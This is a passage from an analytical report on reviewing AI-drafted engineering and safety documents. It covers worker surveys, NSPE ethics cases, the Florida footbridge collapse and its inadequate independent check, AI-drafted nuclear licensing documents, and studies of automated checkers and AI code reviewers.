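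This sample is even less likely to be typical than the company's. The researchers collected about 3,900 public email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn. Even if all 261 original responses came from the emails, the response rate was below 7%. People annoyed by AI submissions also had an obvious reason to respond.

A public authority that approves other people's designs gets drawings from strangers, which a design office rarely does. The authority could set similar entry conditions, such as a list of assumptions and a hand calculation of the total load, and return any submission that lacks them. That would save checking time, although an applicant could also ask an AI model to write the list.

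### Accidents linked to AI-written safety documents

Safety procedures are closer to engineering than most software is, because a missing step can injure the person who follows them. In a survey published in October 2026, 20% of workers reported witnessing an adverse outcome linked to an error in an AI-written safety document.

TRADESAFE, which sells lockout devices that keep a machine switched off while someone works on it, sponsored the survey. According to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026), the survey covered 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades in September. The adverse outcomes they reported included near misses (11%), minor injuries (7%), failed inspections (6%), damage to equipment or property (5%) and serious injuries (3%). These add up to 32%, so some workers must have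 reported more than one kind.

The wording leaves workers to judge the cause themselves. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) describes the outcomes as "linked to" the mistakes, and EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) describes them as "associated with" the mistakes. Nobody investigated the incidents. Two workers at one plant could have reported the same near miss. Workers also may not know who or what wrote a procedure, since only 31% of frontline workers said they could see how their employer produces safety documents.

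It is also unclear which workers the 20% refers to. If it means all 514, about 103 had witnessed an adverse outcome, and the 36% who had seen a faulty AI-written safety document would be about 185 people. But only about 203 workers said that their organisation uses AI to write these documents. It is hard to believe that nearly as many had seen a faulty one, unless many people were guessing or remembering other employers. If the percentages refer only to those 203, about 41 had witnessed an adverse outcome and about 6 a serious injury.

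Even if the 20% figure were firm, it wouldn't show that AI has made safety documents more dangerous. People also write procedures with outdated requirements and missing steps, and the survey has no comparable figure for accidents linked to those.

When asked whether anyone independently reviews AI-drafted safety documents before use, 74% of company leaders said yes, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals, who are best placed to know. Part of the gap may come from how respondents interpreted "independently". A safety manager who corrects an AI draft may not count that as an independent review, while a director who sees that the safety department handled the document may say yes.

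EHS Today restates the 23% as 77% of safety professionals who "do not report" independent review. That is accurate but easy to misread as 77% saying that no review happens, when some of them may not have known whether it does.

In a randomised experiment within the survey, each worker read about a procedure that contained a mistake. Workers were randomly assigned to be told that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it. When the mistake led to a serious injury, 56% blamed the company's leaders or its safety department if the AI draft was unreviewed, compared with 49% if a person had written the procedure and 39% if the AI draft had been reviewed. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between the two AI versions is too large to put down to chance. Managers therefore have some reason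 to want a review on record, but they can get that record even if the reviewer barely reads the document.

### Sponsors and their questions

TRADESAFE gets publicity from an alarming result, while companies that sell software to safety departments have published more optimistic results. The Safety Mag's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption* reports a March 2026 survey by one such company, VelocityEHS, in which 70% of 1,008 safety professionals said they trusted AI-generated insights to inform their decisions. In a survey by the National Safety Council and the software company Wolters Kluwer Enablon, more than 80% of respondents said their organisation was mostly or fully ready to deploy AI, according to Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*.

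These results could all be true, because the same person could trust AI in general, consider their employer ready for it, and have seen a procedure with a missing step. A sponsor can get a convenient headline by choosing which of these to ask about.

Regulators have less to gain than TRADESAFE from reporting errors in AI-written safety policies. Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, listed common errors in these policies and reminded employers that using AI does not replace their duty of due diligence. The warning supports TRADESAFE's claim that such errors occur, but not its percentages.

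### Engineers on AI and checking

Surveys show that AI use in construction is growing quickly. In Britain, 74% of architecture practices used AI for most projects in 2026, up from 59% in 2025, according to a Royal Institute of British Architects survey reported in CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026). Designing Buildings' *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026) reports that 57% of British construction firms use AI more than they did a year ago and 22% don't use it at all.

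"Using AI" can mean anything from summarising a meeting to sizing a beam, and some people may use it without noticing. RICS's *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, based on more than 3,100 responses, notes that the software surveyors use every day now includes AI features. NCSEA's *Structural engineering report explores the future of AI adoption workforce and teams* reports that US structural engineering firms commonly rely on AI built into their existing tools. An office that asks staff to label AI-drafted documents will therefore miss some, as researchers did when they tried to separate human from AI code.

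Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. engineers use AI but only 6% fully trust it* (2026) reports a survey in which 52% of engineers said they check AI output with quick manual calculations and 29% said they compare it with textbooks or manuals. Quick calculations are sensible but catch only large errors. Only 9% of the engineers thought AI improved accuracy, while 71% said it saved time.

The 52% figure doesn't show how often these engineers do the calculation, or whether they still do it when ten drafts arrive on the same day. A better survey would ask each engineer how many hours they spent checking the last calculation drafted by AI and the last one prepared by a colleague. Professional liability insurers could put both questions on their renewal forms and later compare the answers with claims, although firms would have a reason to exaggerate their checking hours to get a lower premium.

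Lockhart (2026), in *Digital reflections*, says that members of the Institution of Structural Engineers are adopting digital tools quickly but often lack guidance on using them consistently. In the institution's review of more than 900 CROSS reports, 43% involved digital technology, including 22% with calculation errors and 13% with errors in building models. These figures aren't specific to AI. Engineers now do most calculations on a computer, so a large share of reports would involve digital technology even if computers caused no extra errors.

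Practitioners ASCE interviewed in 2026 described more specific pressures on checking. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, expects that a model that is right 98% of the time will make the remaining 2% harder to find. The experiments on rare errors support that worry, although fewer errors in total could still get past checkers. Alastair MacGregor of the engineering firm WSP said that engineers need time to digest the solutions AI produces. But Niknaz Aftahi, who runs a platform for construction technology, said that clients already expect to pay less for work that AI speeds up. If fees fall along with drafting time, firms may struggle to pay for as many hours of checking.

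Reynolds also doubted that faster design alone would lead the market to start ten times as many building projects. The risk is that firms will cut staff instead, and Aftahi predicted that two or three architects would probably replace ten. Firms that lay off designers cannot move them into checking when the number of drafts grows.

There may also be fewer people able to check documents in future. In the British architects' survey, 61% expected AI to make it harder for people early in their careers to gain essential skills and experience. Reviewing used to be one way to pass on skills, but 62% of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question about this said their exchanges with authors now feel less like mentoring. One interviewee described being only a go-between because authors pass review comments on to an AI model.

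## Cases from engineering practice and professional rules

In surveys, many reviewers say they are short of time, but the surveys don't show which checks they skip as a result. Individual cases sometimes show this, and also how professional bodies respond when engineers sign work they have not fully checked.

### Too many plans to review

The chief engineer in case 86-02 sealed plans without reviewing them in detail. According to NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, he did help to set the concept and requirements for each design, review parts of it as the work progressed, and answer technical questions. Some of the plans came from licensed engineers who had not added their own seals, and others from graduates without a licence.

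NSPE's code lets engineers seal only work done under their "direction and control". The society's ethics board ruled against the engineer partly because it thought the dictionary definitions of those two words suggested that an engineer must perform every task behind the plans. No chief engineer of a large firm could do that. The board softened the ruling in case 90-06, saying the code must not set an "impossible or idealistic standard". It called the change a clarification, but an engineer who relied on the second ruling would run a firm very differently from one who relied on the first.

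The first ruling also pointed to a workable alternative, in which each licensed engineer seals the part he or she prepared and the chief engineer answers for how the parts fit together. Each engineer then vouches for work he or she knows well. This doesn't help with an AI draft, because no licensed engineer prepared it. Somebody has to learn the design well enough to answer for it, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

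Neither ruling limits how many plans one person may seal in a month or sets how long a review should take. The case also contains no mention of errors in the plans, so it isn't evidence that the shortage of review time led to missed errors.

Case 90-06 was about computer-aided drafting. The board expected AI to follow soon, and worried that because a computer system had worked well for engineers before, they would adopt its solution without fully understanding it.

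### Two AI drafts and one careful review

The board returned to this worry more than thirty years later in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In that case, a client hires an environmental engineer to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's reports has just retired. The engineer has AI software draft both the report and the design documents, using a drafting tool new to the market that the engineer has never tried.

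The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online for copied phrases. He or she gave the plans and specifications only a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site.

The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The client sent back the design documents after noticing that they had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations require.

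These are a mismatch and an omission. A client with no engineering staff might well have missed both, so this client caught them partly by luck.

The engineer also seems to have put the effort in the wrong place. The case describes someone with strong technical skills who lacked confidence as a writer and checked the report more carefully than the plans. The plans could do more harm, since people would build from them. The case doesn't explain why the engineer did this, but an office that lets people decide for themselves what to check closely may get the same result.

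The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical, because the engineer had verified the content but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. It accepted the use of AI for the plans, but found it unethical to seal them without proper control of the tool and its output. It also found that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although it favoured openness.

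The third conclusion is the least helpful for checking. A client who knows AI drafted the plans can look at them more closely, or ask to see how the engineer verified them. The board itself argues in its discussion that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with this conclusion.

The board also wrote that AI-generated work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". If firms followed this, their checking hours would have to grow as fast as their output. But the board did not discuss volume, and this engineer had only two documents to deal with and was short of checking because of the loss of a reviewer.

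The case is useful as a statement of professional standards but much weaker as evidence of what happens in practice. The board publishes its cases without names and describes case 90-06 as a hypothetical, so this one may not describe a real project.

### The Florida footbridge

On 15 March 2018, a new footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing six people and injuring ten. The contractor had moved the 53-metre main span into place five days earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), gives an unusually full account of the design error and the independent check that missed it.

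The bridge had a concrete deck and a concrete roof, joined by a single line of sloping and upright concrete members along the middle. At the north end, a sloping member met the deck and pushed on it in two directions. The sideways part of the push tended to slide the member off the end of the deck, and the downward part pressed it in place. Steel bars crossing the joint also held it. The design code's formula, with the small terms left out, is

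sliding resistance = friction factor × (steel area × steel strength + downward force)

The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, got both the sliding force and the resistance wrong. It designed the joint for a sliding force of just under 1 million pounds. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each built a separate model of the span, and all four got about 1.8 million.

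The error in the resistance is easier to make. To be safe, designers usually multiply a structure's weight by 1.25. But at this joint, more weight meant more downward force, so the same factor made the joint look stronger. The highway administration strongly recommends a factor of 0.90 here. FIGG also counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be on the bridge. Its figure for the resistance was about 20% higher than the highway administration's.

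Together, the two errors made the joint look more than twice as safe as it was. The design put eight steel bars across the joint, but the investigators roughly calculated that it needed the equivalent of about 30.

These were not arithmetic errors, but a simple comparison would have exposed part of the problem. FIGG had run several computer models of the bridge, and one gave a sliding force of about 2 million pounds at this joint, twice the figure the firm used. The investigators could not find out why FIGG set that result aside.

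FIGG disputes the finding. Construction Dive reports that the firm hired forensic engineers, who blamed the builders for not roughening the surface under the sloping member, as the state's standard specification required. NTSB replies that the joint would have been too weak even with a rough surface. FIGG's own calculations assumed a surface roughened to a quarter of an inch, but its drawings specified this only at some other joints. A checker who compared the drawings with the calculations could have found the mismatch.

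### What the independent reviewer left out

Florida's transport department required an independent check because the design was unusual. Its manual requires the reviewer to verify the design separately with different software, not just check the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do this. In June 2016 the department told FIGG that it needed an outside firm, which FIGG had not budgeted for.

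The engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000 and promised a very thorough review. Two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten.

Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and checked the forces in the members, but he did not analyse the connections between them or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that the designer had not agreed to the time and money for it. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reduced the scope of the contract. The firm nevertheless certified that it had independently verified the plans and that they met the state and federal requirements.

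The exponential curve describes this check poorly. If ten weeks of review would have found 80% of the errors, the curve predicts that seven weeks would find 68%. But a hurried reviewer may skip some tasks entirely rather than do everything a little less thoroughly. This one left out a whole category of work, so his chance of finding the fatal error fell to nearly zero, though he may have checked the members as well as ever. Only the reviewer himself attributed the omission to the fee and the deadline, and he had an obvious reason to do so.

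Louis Berger was not qualified for the job either. In 2013 the transport department had rejected its application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers lacked the experience. The department's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and neither FIGG nor the department checked. So more time alone might not have been enough. The NTSB names the inadequate review as a contributing cause of the collapse, after FIGG's calculation errors.

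There was one more chance to catch the error when the joint cracked loudly as the builders removed the temporary supports on 24 February. Over the next three weeks, the cracks grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers usually accept. FIGG decided to tighten the steel rods inside the sloping member, and nobody independent reviewed the plan. Tightening the rods added about 1.6 pounds of sliding force for every pound of helpful downward force, and the bridge fell just after the workers finished.

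FIGG designed the bridge in 2016 and 2017, before AI models could draft such a design. The case is still relevant to AI drafting because FIGG chose its own reviewer and negotiated the fee, which ended up $2,000 below the cheapest rival bid. If fees were lower for AI-drafted designs, there would be more pressure to keep the check cheap.

### Safety documents for nuclear plants

A company that wants to build a commercial reactor in the United States has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor will be safe. Test reactors at government sites need approval from the Department of Energy instead. In both cases, specialists write long documents that describe the plant, its hazards, possible accidents and the equipment meant to prevent them. In 2026 the department's laboratories began to test whether AI could write the first drafts of these documents.

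Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, had a Microsoft tool write one chapter for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. Nuclear safety experts judged it an acceptable first draft and expected such drafts to cut the work by about half. This forecast is based on an old model, GPT-4o, which was the only one available on the laboratory's secure government system and was due for retirement the next month.

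A second test used Everstar's tool Gordian. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Gordian had converted a safety analysis for a generic reactor into a section of an NRC licence application. Gordian took one day to produce the 208-page document, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. AI may also be used for plants that already operate. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) has tested language models on requests to amend a licence so that a plant can produce more power.

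The department's announcement praised the draft's quality, rigour and depth. Its spokesperson was more modest in Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), saying the expert who reviewed the draft found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first version that others will correct. The tool also had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range.

That confusion could be dangerous. Suppose a plant normally runs its coolant at 700 to 750 degrees and must never let it exceed 900. If a draft swaps two of these numbers, a reviewer who only follows the citations will still find each one in the cited source. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know what each number is for.

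The department wants experts to spend less time writing and more time refining and reviewing. This could work well if they get enough time to review. The human team produced 7 to 10 pages per working day. To keep up with a tool that writes 208 pages a day, one reviewer would have to finish a page every 2.3 minutes for eight hours. In practice the tool won't run every day, because few companies have a reactor to license. The greater risk is probably that applicants will revise and resubmit more often, since a new version takes so little work.

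Critics object to the whole approach. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) treats generative AI as one of three ways governments and companies are trying to fast-track nuclear projects, along with loosening safety rules and promoting new reactor types. AI Now also criticised a plan by Microsoft and the reactor company Westinghouse to speed up licensing with AI. The news site Red Hot Cyber summarises the argument as being that licensing is a process of analysis and discussion, and that treating it as document production could turn some safety checks into a formality.

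Supporters answer that people stay in control. The department says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". The spokesperson also told Nuclear News that Gordian can find missing or inconsistent information that human reviewers might miss even after several rounds.

Much depends on whether writing the document is part of the safety analysis. An engineer who has to explain in writing why a pump can't fail may realise that it can. In the Gordian test, experts had already written the safety analysis and the AI only rearranged it for a different regulator, so little of this thinking could be lost. The critics' argument is much stronger where AI writes the original analysis. Neither side has published a count of the errors in AI and human drafts of the same chapter, which would be a fairly easy way to settle part of the dispute.

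The regulator is also under orders to move faster. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that an executive order directed the commission to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July. The commission proposed further changes to licensing and oversight in September, and on 22 October it finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants reuse analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. That rule should make conversions like Gordian's more useful.

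NRC staff also use AI, and an NRC official said in June that it was shortening reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports a saving of months. This may be a real gain, since much of a review consists of searching old documents. But a shorter review is an improvement only if staff find as many errors as before, which the time saved doesn't measure. The number of experienced reviewers also matters, because the commission, like a patent office, cannot choose how many applications it receives.

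The Gordian project's next steps include a pilot with real safety documents from willing participants and a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. The team also wants a formal working group with the NRC.

### Harm from AI-drafted documents

None of these cases shows an AI-drafted engineering document causing an injury or structural failure. In the groundwater case, the client found the errors before anyone built from the plans. The two nuclear drafts describe reactors that nobody is going to build. The accidents workers reported in the TRADESAFE survey come closer, but nobody investigated whether AI-written procedures caused them.

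This is only slightly reassuring, because AI models that can draw a usable set of house plans have existed for only a few months, and a weak beam can stand for decades. An investigator would also need to know who or what drafted the document. The NTSB had FIGG's calculations for the footbridge, but they weren't detailed enough to show exactly where the error in the sliding force came from. With an AI draft and no record of the inputs, the investigators might have had even less evidence.

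### What the new rules require

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), issued by North Carolina's licensing board, says engineers should keep records of the data they give an AI tool, how they assessed the tool and how they validated its output. These records would help someone investigating an engineer's use of AI. Under the guidelines, engineers may use AI only for work they are already competent to do, and only with data they have verified.

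The guidelines set no limit on volume and do not require engineers to record how long they spent checking. They mostly restate that whoever signs is responsible, but they also require the engineer to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". If engineers had to actually reproduce every AI draft, this would sharply limit volume, because each document would take as long as it did before AI. But the rule requires only the ability, so an engineer who could design any one of fifty beams by hand may seal all fifty without designing any of them by hand.

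The guidelines also tell engineers to review work in progress as well as the final product. That works when a junior colleague spends two weeks on a design. But an AI draft may arrive complete in ten minutes, so the engineer would have to ask for it in stages to review it in progress. The society's ethics board suggests something similar when it compares AI to an intern. In that comparison, the engineer sets guidelines and constraints at the start, then challenges the intern's proposals.

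In November 2026, the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), a British body whose members design systems such as heating and ventilation, published a position statement on responsible AI. In *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*, Traviss (2026) summarises it as covering opportunities, risks and safeguards, but does not say whether the safeguards include a limit on volume or a record of checking time. According to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*, the group set up to write the statement includes engineers, architects, a lawyer who specialises in AI and people from AI start-ups.

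British surveyors have had a professional standard on AI since 9 March 2026. RICS's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025) is meant to keep surveyors in control of their work, and it applies to AI outputs that have a material impact on the service. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* gives the example of an AI summary of a lease that misses an unusual break clause. A similar test of material impact could help an engineering office focus its checking where errors do the most harm, which the engineer in the groundwater case failed to do. The office would also need a rule for deciding what is material before anyone has read the document closely.

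Making the signer responsible gives engineers a strong reason to check carefully but no extra time to do it. The chief engineer in case 86-02 was fully responsible for every plan he sealed, but he still couldn't review them all.

A rule requiring checkers to record their time would not be hard to write, since structural checkers in the German state of Hesse already report the hours they bill for each job. But hours alone would not have exposed the problem in Florida, where the reviewer, Louis Berger, did several weeks of real work on the wrong parts of the bridge. NTSB recommended that the state require reviewers of such bridges to verify the forces at every connection and to prove that they are qualified before they certify anything. If Louis Berger had also had to list the connections it had analysed, the list would have been empty, and the transport department might have questioned the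 review.

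## Studies of automated checkers

If AI can draft a calculation in minutes, software may be able to check it just as quickly, and an office could then issue more drafts without spending more hours on checking. Success depends on the kind of software, because a program that compares numbers misses different errors from an AI model that reads documents.

### One wrong bar size

Take the mismatch from the office beam, where the calculation calls for six 25-millimetre bars and the drawing shows six 20-millimetre bars.

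A rule-based checker applies conditions written in advance. A clash check, one common type, detects objects that occupy the same space in a 3D model. It would find a duct running through the bars if the model contained both, but it would pass bars that are too thin. A check against the building code's minimum amount of steel would pass them too, since the minimum for a beam this size is roughly 300 square millimetres and the six thin bars provide 1,885.

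Separate software that recalculates the beam's strength would catch the error if it took the bars from the drawing. The drawn bars can resist a bending moment of about 250 kilonewton-metres, but the load produces 327. If the software takes the bars from the designer's calculation file instead, it will use six 25-millimetre bars and pass the beam. A rule that compares the two bar sizes also works, provided the software can read both numbers and match them to the same beam.

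An executable test runs a program and compares the result with a known answer. An engineering office can use one to check a script that draws beams. For example, the test could give the script a beam that needs six 25-millimetre bars and fail if the script draws anything else. This catches a fault in the script, but not changes a drafter makes to the drawing afterwards.

An AI model reads both documents and comments if the bar sizes differ. Nobody has to write a rule first, so the model might also flag the forgotten duct. However, it may misread a number, look at the wrong beam or never make the comparison.

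### Reading the drawing

Many offices exchange drawings as flat pages, so software has to identify what the lines represent before it can apply any rule. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed geometric rules to find and measure beams, and an AI model only to interpret symbols and notes. The model's role is limited because four AI models averaged 58% in a test the paper cites of simple visual tasks, such as counting where lines cross, and a single plan can contain 85 beams. A person still has to review the result, because a wrong interpretation can pass the system's checks.

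AI models seem to have more trouble connecting items on a drawing than reading them. *LED-BENCH* (2026) tests models on questions about large engineering drawings. In a sample of model errors, only 12% came from misreading a detail, while 47% came from failing to work out how items relate to each other. A model checking the office beam would probably read "20" correctly but might attach it to a neighboring beam.

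In *AEC-Bench*, Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real construction drawings from public projects. One task was to check whether notes describe the parts they point to. Two of the errors could be found from the text alone, and the four models tested scored almost perfectly on those. The other ten required following a pointer line to the part it touches, and the models averaged 5% on them. The models had looked at images of the sheets but could not use them to judge the notes correctly.

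Twelve errors is a small sample, and the models date from early 2026. Newer models are probably better, since GPT-6 Astra scored 93 out of 100 on questions about single bridge and tunnel sheets. Three of the four researchers work for Nomic, whose drawing tools the study tested, although those tools did not help on this task.

False alarms were the main trouble in another task, checking contractors' product submissions against the drawings and specifications. No model scored above 23 out of 100, and Mankodiya and colleagues report that the models tended to list too many problems.

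*AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a system, developed at Brunel University London and Shenyang University, that divides the work differently. AI extracts the dimensions and tolerances, approved rules outside the AI model determine whether they comply, and an engineer releases the result. If the drawing lacks information that a rule needs, the system refers the question to an engineer. This design would suit the office beam well, because a simple rule can compare 20 with 25 without a language model.

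Nobody has yet measured how well the whole design works. Chen and Cheng tried parts of it on a few cases, including a deliberate tolerance mismatch, but people had typed in the values. Their trial therefore skipped the step where the models in the drawing tests made most of their mistakes.

### Trials by building authorities

Building authorities have less reason than vendors to exaggerate a tool's accuracy. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a 2025 trial of CivCheck, which uses AI to read application documents and applies fixed rules to what it reads. The trial covered small housing, such as townhouses.

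The first test checked whether CivCheck could spot incomplete applications. City staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending back 29 applications. CivCheck had no rule for 35 of these. It found 48 of the other 55 (87%), or 53% of all 90. It also asked for a land survey in four cases where staff had decided none was necessary, in one case because all the work was inside an existing basement.

The second test consisted of 1,262 checks for compliance with zoning and building codes on 57 applications. CivCheck agreed with the city's reviewers 91.7% of the time. In 6.4% of the checks (about 81), it passed something a reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9% (about 24), it flagged something the reviewer accepted. The report calls the missed corrections "false positives", which many readers will take to mean false alarms.

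The 91.7% measures how often CivCheck agreed with reviewers, not the share of faults it found, and most of the checks probably involved nothing wrong. If reviewers wanted corrections in 20% of the checks, CivCheck would have missed 6.4 of every 20 faults and found 68%. If they wanted corrections in only 10%, it would have found 36%, and a tool that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers 90% of the time. The city also counted a reviewer's silence as agreement, and the company adjusted its rules during the trial.

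Only two of the 67 code checks were structural, and they covered general design criteria and foundation drainage. The trial therefore gives no evidence on whether software can catch a beam with too little steel. The City of Seattle recommends that the next pilot check only for completeness. It estimates that even the first test's rules would have cut the median time to pass this stage from 54.5 days to 29, assuming applicants fixed everything the tool found.

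Other authorities are trying such tools. CivCheck says it works with more than 20 cities, according to Missoula Current's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*. The City of Toronto describes a pilot that looks for missing documents and inconsistent information.

Thibault (2026), in *Trust but verify*, reports that the contractor Novo Construction uses a similar tool, BuildCheck, to compare drawing packages, and that its chief information officer described the time saved. This is one customer's anecdote, and time saved doesn't show how many differences the tool missed.

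### False alarms in AI code review

Programmers have used AI reviewers for longer, so there is more evidence on how people respond to the reviewers' comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that developers had answered. Developers accepted 36% of them, rejected 56% and discussed the rest. Comments about whether the code works were more likely to be invalid than comments about how easy it would be to maintain.

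The 56% includes comments that developers rejected as redundant or outside the scope of the change, so it is not a false alarm rate. But someone still had to read each one. Suppose an AI reviewer makes ten comments on each of an office's 20 weekly packages, and a checker needs six minutes to assess each comment. That takes 20 of the office's 40 checking hours, and if 56% of the comments lead to no change, about 11 of those hours are wasted. The tool still saves time if the other comments identify errors that the checker would have needed more than 20 hours to find.

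AI reviewers can achieve high detection rates. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 AI models reviewed code that describes computer chip circuits. On average, they rejected 96% of the faulty designs, and 90% for a reason that identified a real fault. But they also routinely rejected correct designs. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer that rejected every design would also reject 100% of the faulty ones.

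*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Reviews that involved AI agents often led to faster decisions but not to better review quality. In software, a faster decision of the same quality is still a gain, but a design office can't count on that gain because it has far fewer automatic tests to catch what a quick review misses.

### Workload after Copilot's reviewer

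An AI reviewer can also change how much people submit. GitHub introduced one as part of Copilot in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, a study from Tilburg University, followed maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide what to merge. Of these, 689 came to use the reviewer and 1,902 did not.

The study measured how each maintainer's monthly figures changed after Copilot first appeared in their reviews. It then subtracted the change over the same months among maintainers who weren't yet using Copilot. This removes both shared trends and lasting differences between maintainers.

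| Measure | Estimated change with Copilot's reviewer |
|---|---|
| Requests a maintainer reviewed | +10% |
| Review comments per request | +14% |
| Requests from people | +8% |
| Requests from bots | +5% |
| Lines added per request from a person | −14% |
| Files changed per request from a person | −34% |
| Lines added per request from a bot | +4% |

The researchers conclude that the tool added to maintainers' total workload. They argue that instant, predictable feedback makes it easier to submit a change, but a person still has to decide whether to merge it. Requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's level, while requests from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were older programs that follow fixed rules. AI agents accounted for only 1.7% of all requests, so they were not the main source of the extra work.

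The study did not measure hours, and the rise in workload is less certain than the table suggests. People sent 8% more requests, but each was 14% shorter, so maintainers may have had slightly less human code to read. It is also unclear whether the 14% rise in comments includes Copilot's own. Maintainers chose when to start using Copilot, and if some turned it on because they were already getting more requests, the study would wrongly attribute part of that increase to the tool. To reduce this problem, the researchers left out each maintainer's first request with Copilot, but that wouldn't correct for an increase that lasted weeks.

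The study is still good evidence that faster checking doesn't necessarily reduce reviewers' work. A tool like Seattle's may avoid the problem because applicants use it before they submit, so repeated runs take up none of the reviewers' time. If an office runs the tool after submission, every new round can add to someone's queue.

### A million lines in 11 days

The most impressive example of automated checking at high volume is a software project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Under Sumner's supervision, about 64 copies of a Claude model at a time rewrote Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, and the change added just over a million lines. At the recommended 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years, to read the added lines.

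Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which were written in a third language and so could run against both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million comparisons between what the program did and what it should do. On the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 failed. Sumner merged the new version only after every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports and he had confirmed that the tests had actually run.

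Two more copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changed lines and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught at least one bug that would have freed the same memory twice, in code that looked plausible and compiled without errors.

Nineteen known faults still got through, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. One line of code worked in developers' builds but disappeared from the released version. Another change lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Presumably no test used that many names.

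Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so some caution about the account is reasonable. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, which supports Sumner's statement that people already use the new version.

This project was unusually easy to test because the old program showed what the new one should do in almost any situation, and Bun's developers had already written the tests.

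### What could replace those tests for a building

Engineers can't compare a new office building with an earlier version, but they can test parts of its design. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) copies the software approach with three layers of checks. The first layer runs the analysis software on ten standard structures, two for each of five types. Where theory gives an exact answer, the software must match it to within 1%. The second layer checks whether the AI has built the right model of the structure, and the third checks the results against the building code.

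For the office beam, similar tests could read the bars and dimensions from the drawing, apply the load from the brief and recalculate the strength. They would check that the beam can resist 327 kilonewton-metres, that the support forces add up to 363 kilonewtons and that the beam doesn't sag too much. A computer could run these tests on every beam after every revision, even in a week when the office had fifty packages. They would catch the thin bars and a late change that someone made to the calculation but not to the drawing.

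The tests would not catch a wrong load in the brief, and they would catch the forgotten duct only if somebody had written a test for it. They could also repeat the designer's mistake. If the designer wrongly treats the ends of the beam as fixed and the test copies that assumption, both will give the same wrong moment. Somebody independent of the draft therefore has to decide what the tests assume. For the Florida footbridge, a test that took the sliding force from the designer's calculation would not have shown that the calculated force was far too low.

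This would still save a lot of checking time if many buildings could share the same tests. A checker could spend a day verifying a set of beam tests and then use it for years, entering only the loads and supports for each new job. It would save the least time on unusual connections, because an office may design each one only once.

### Shared blind spots

Adding a second automated checker costs little, so an office might hope to catch nearly everything by using several. How much a second checker adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first:

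share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

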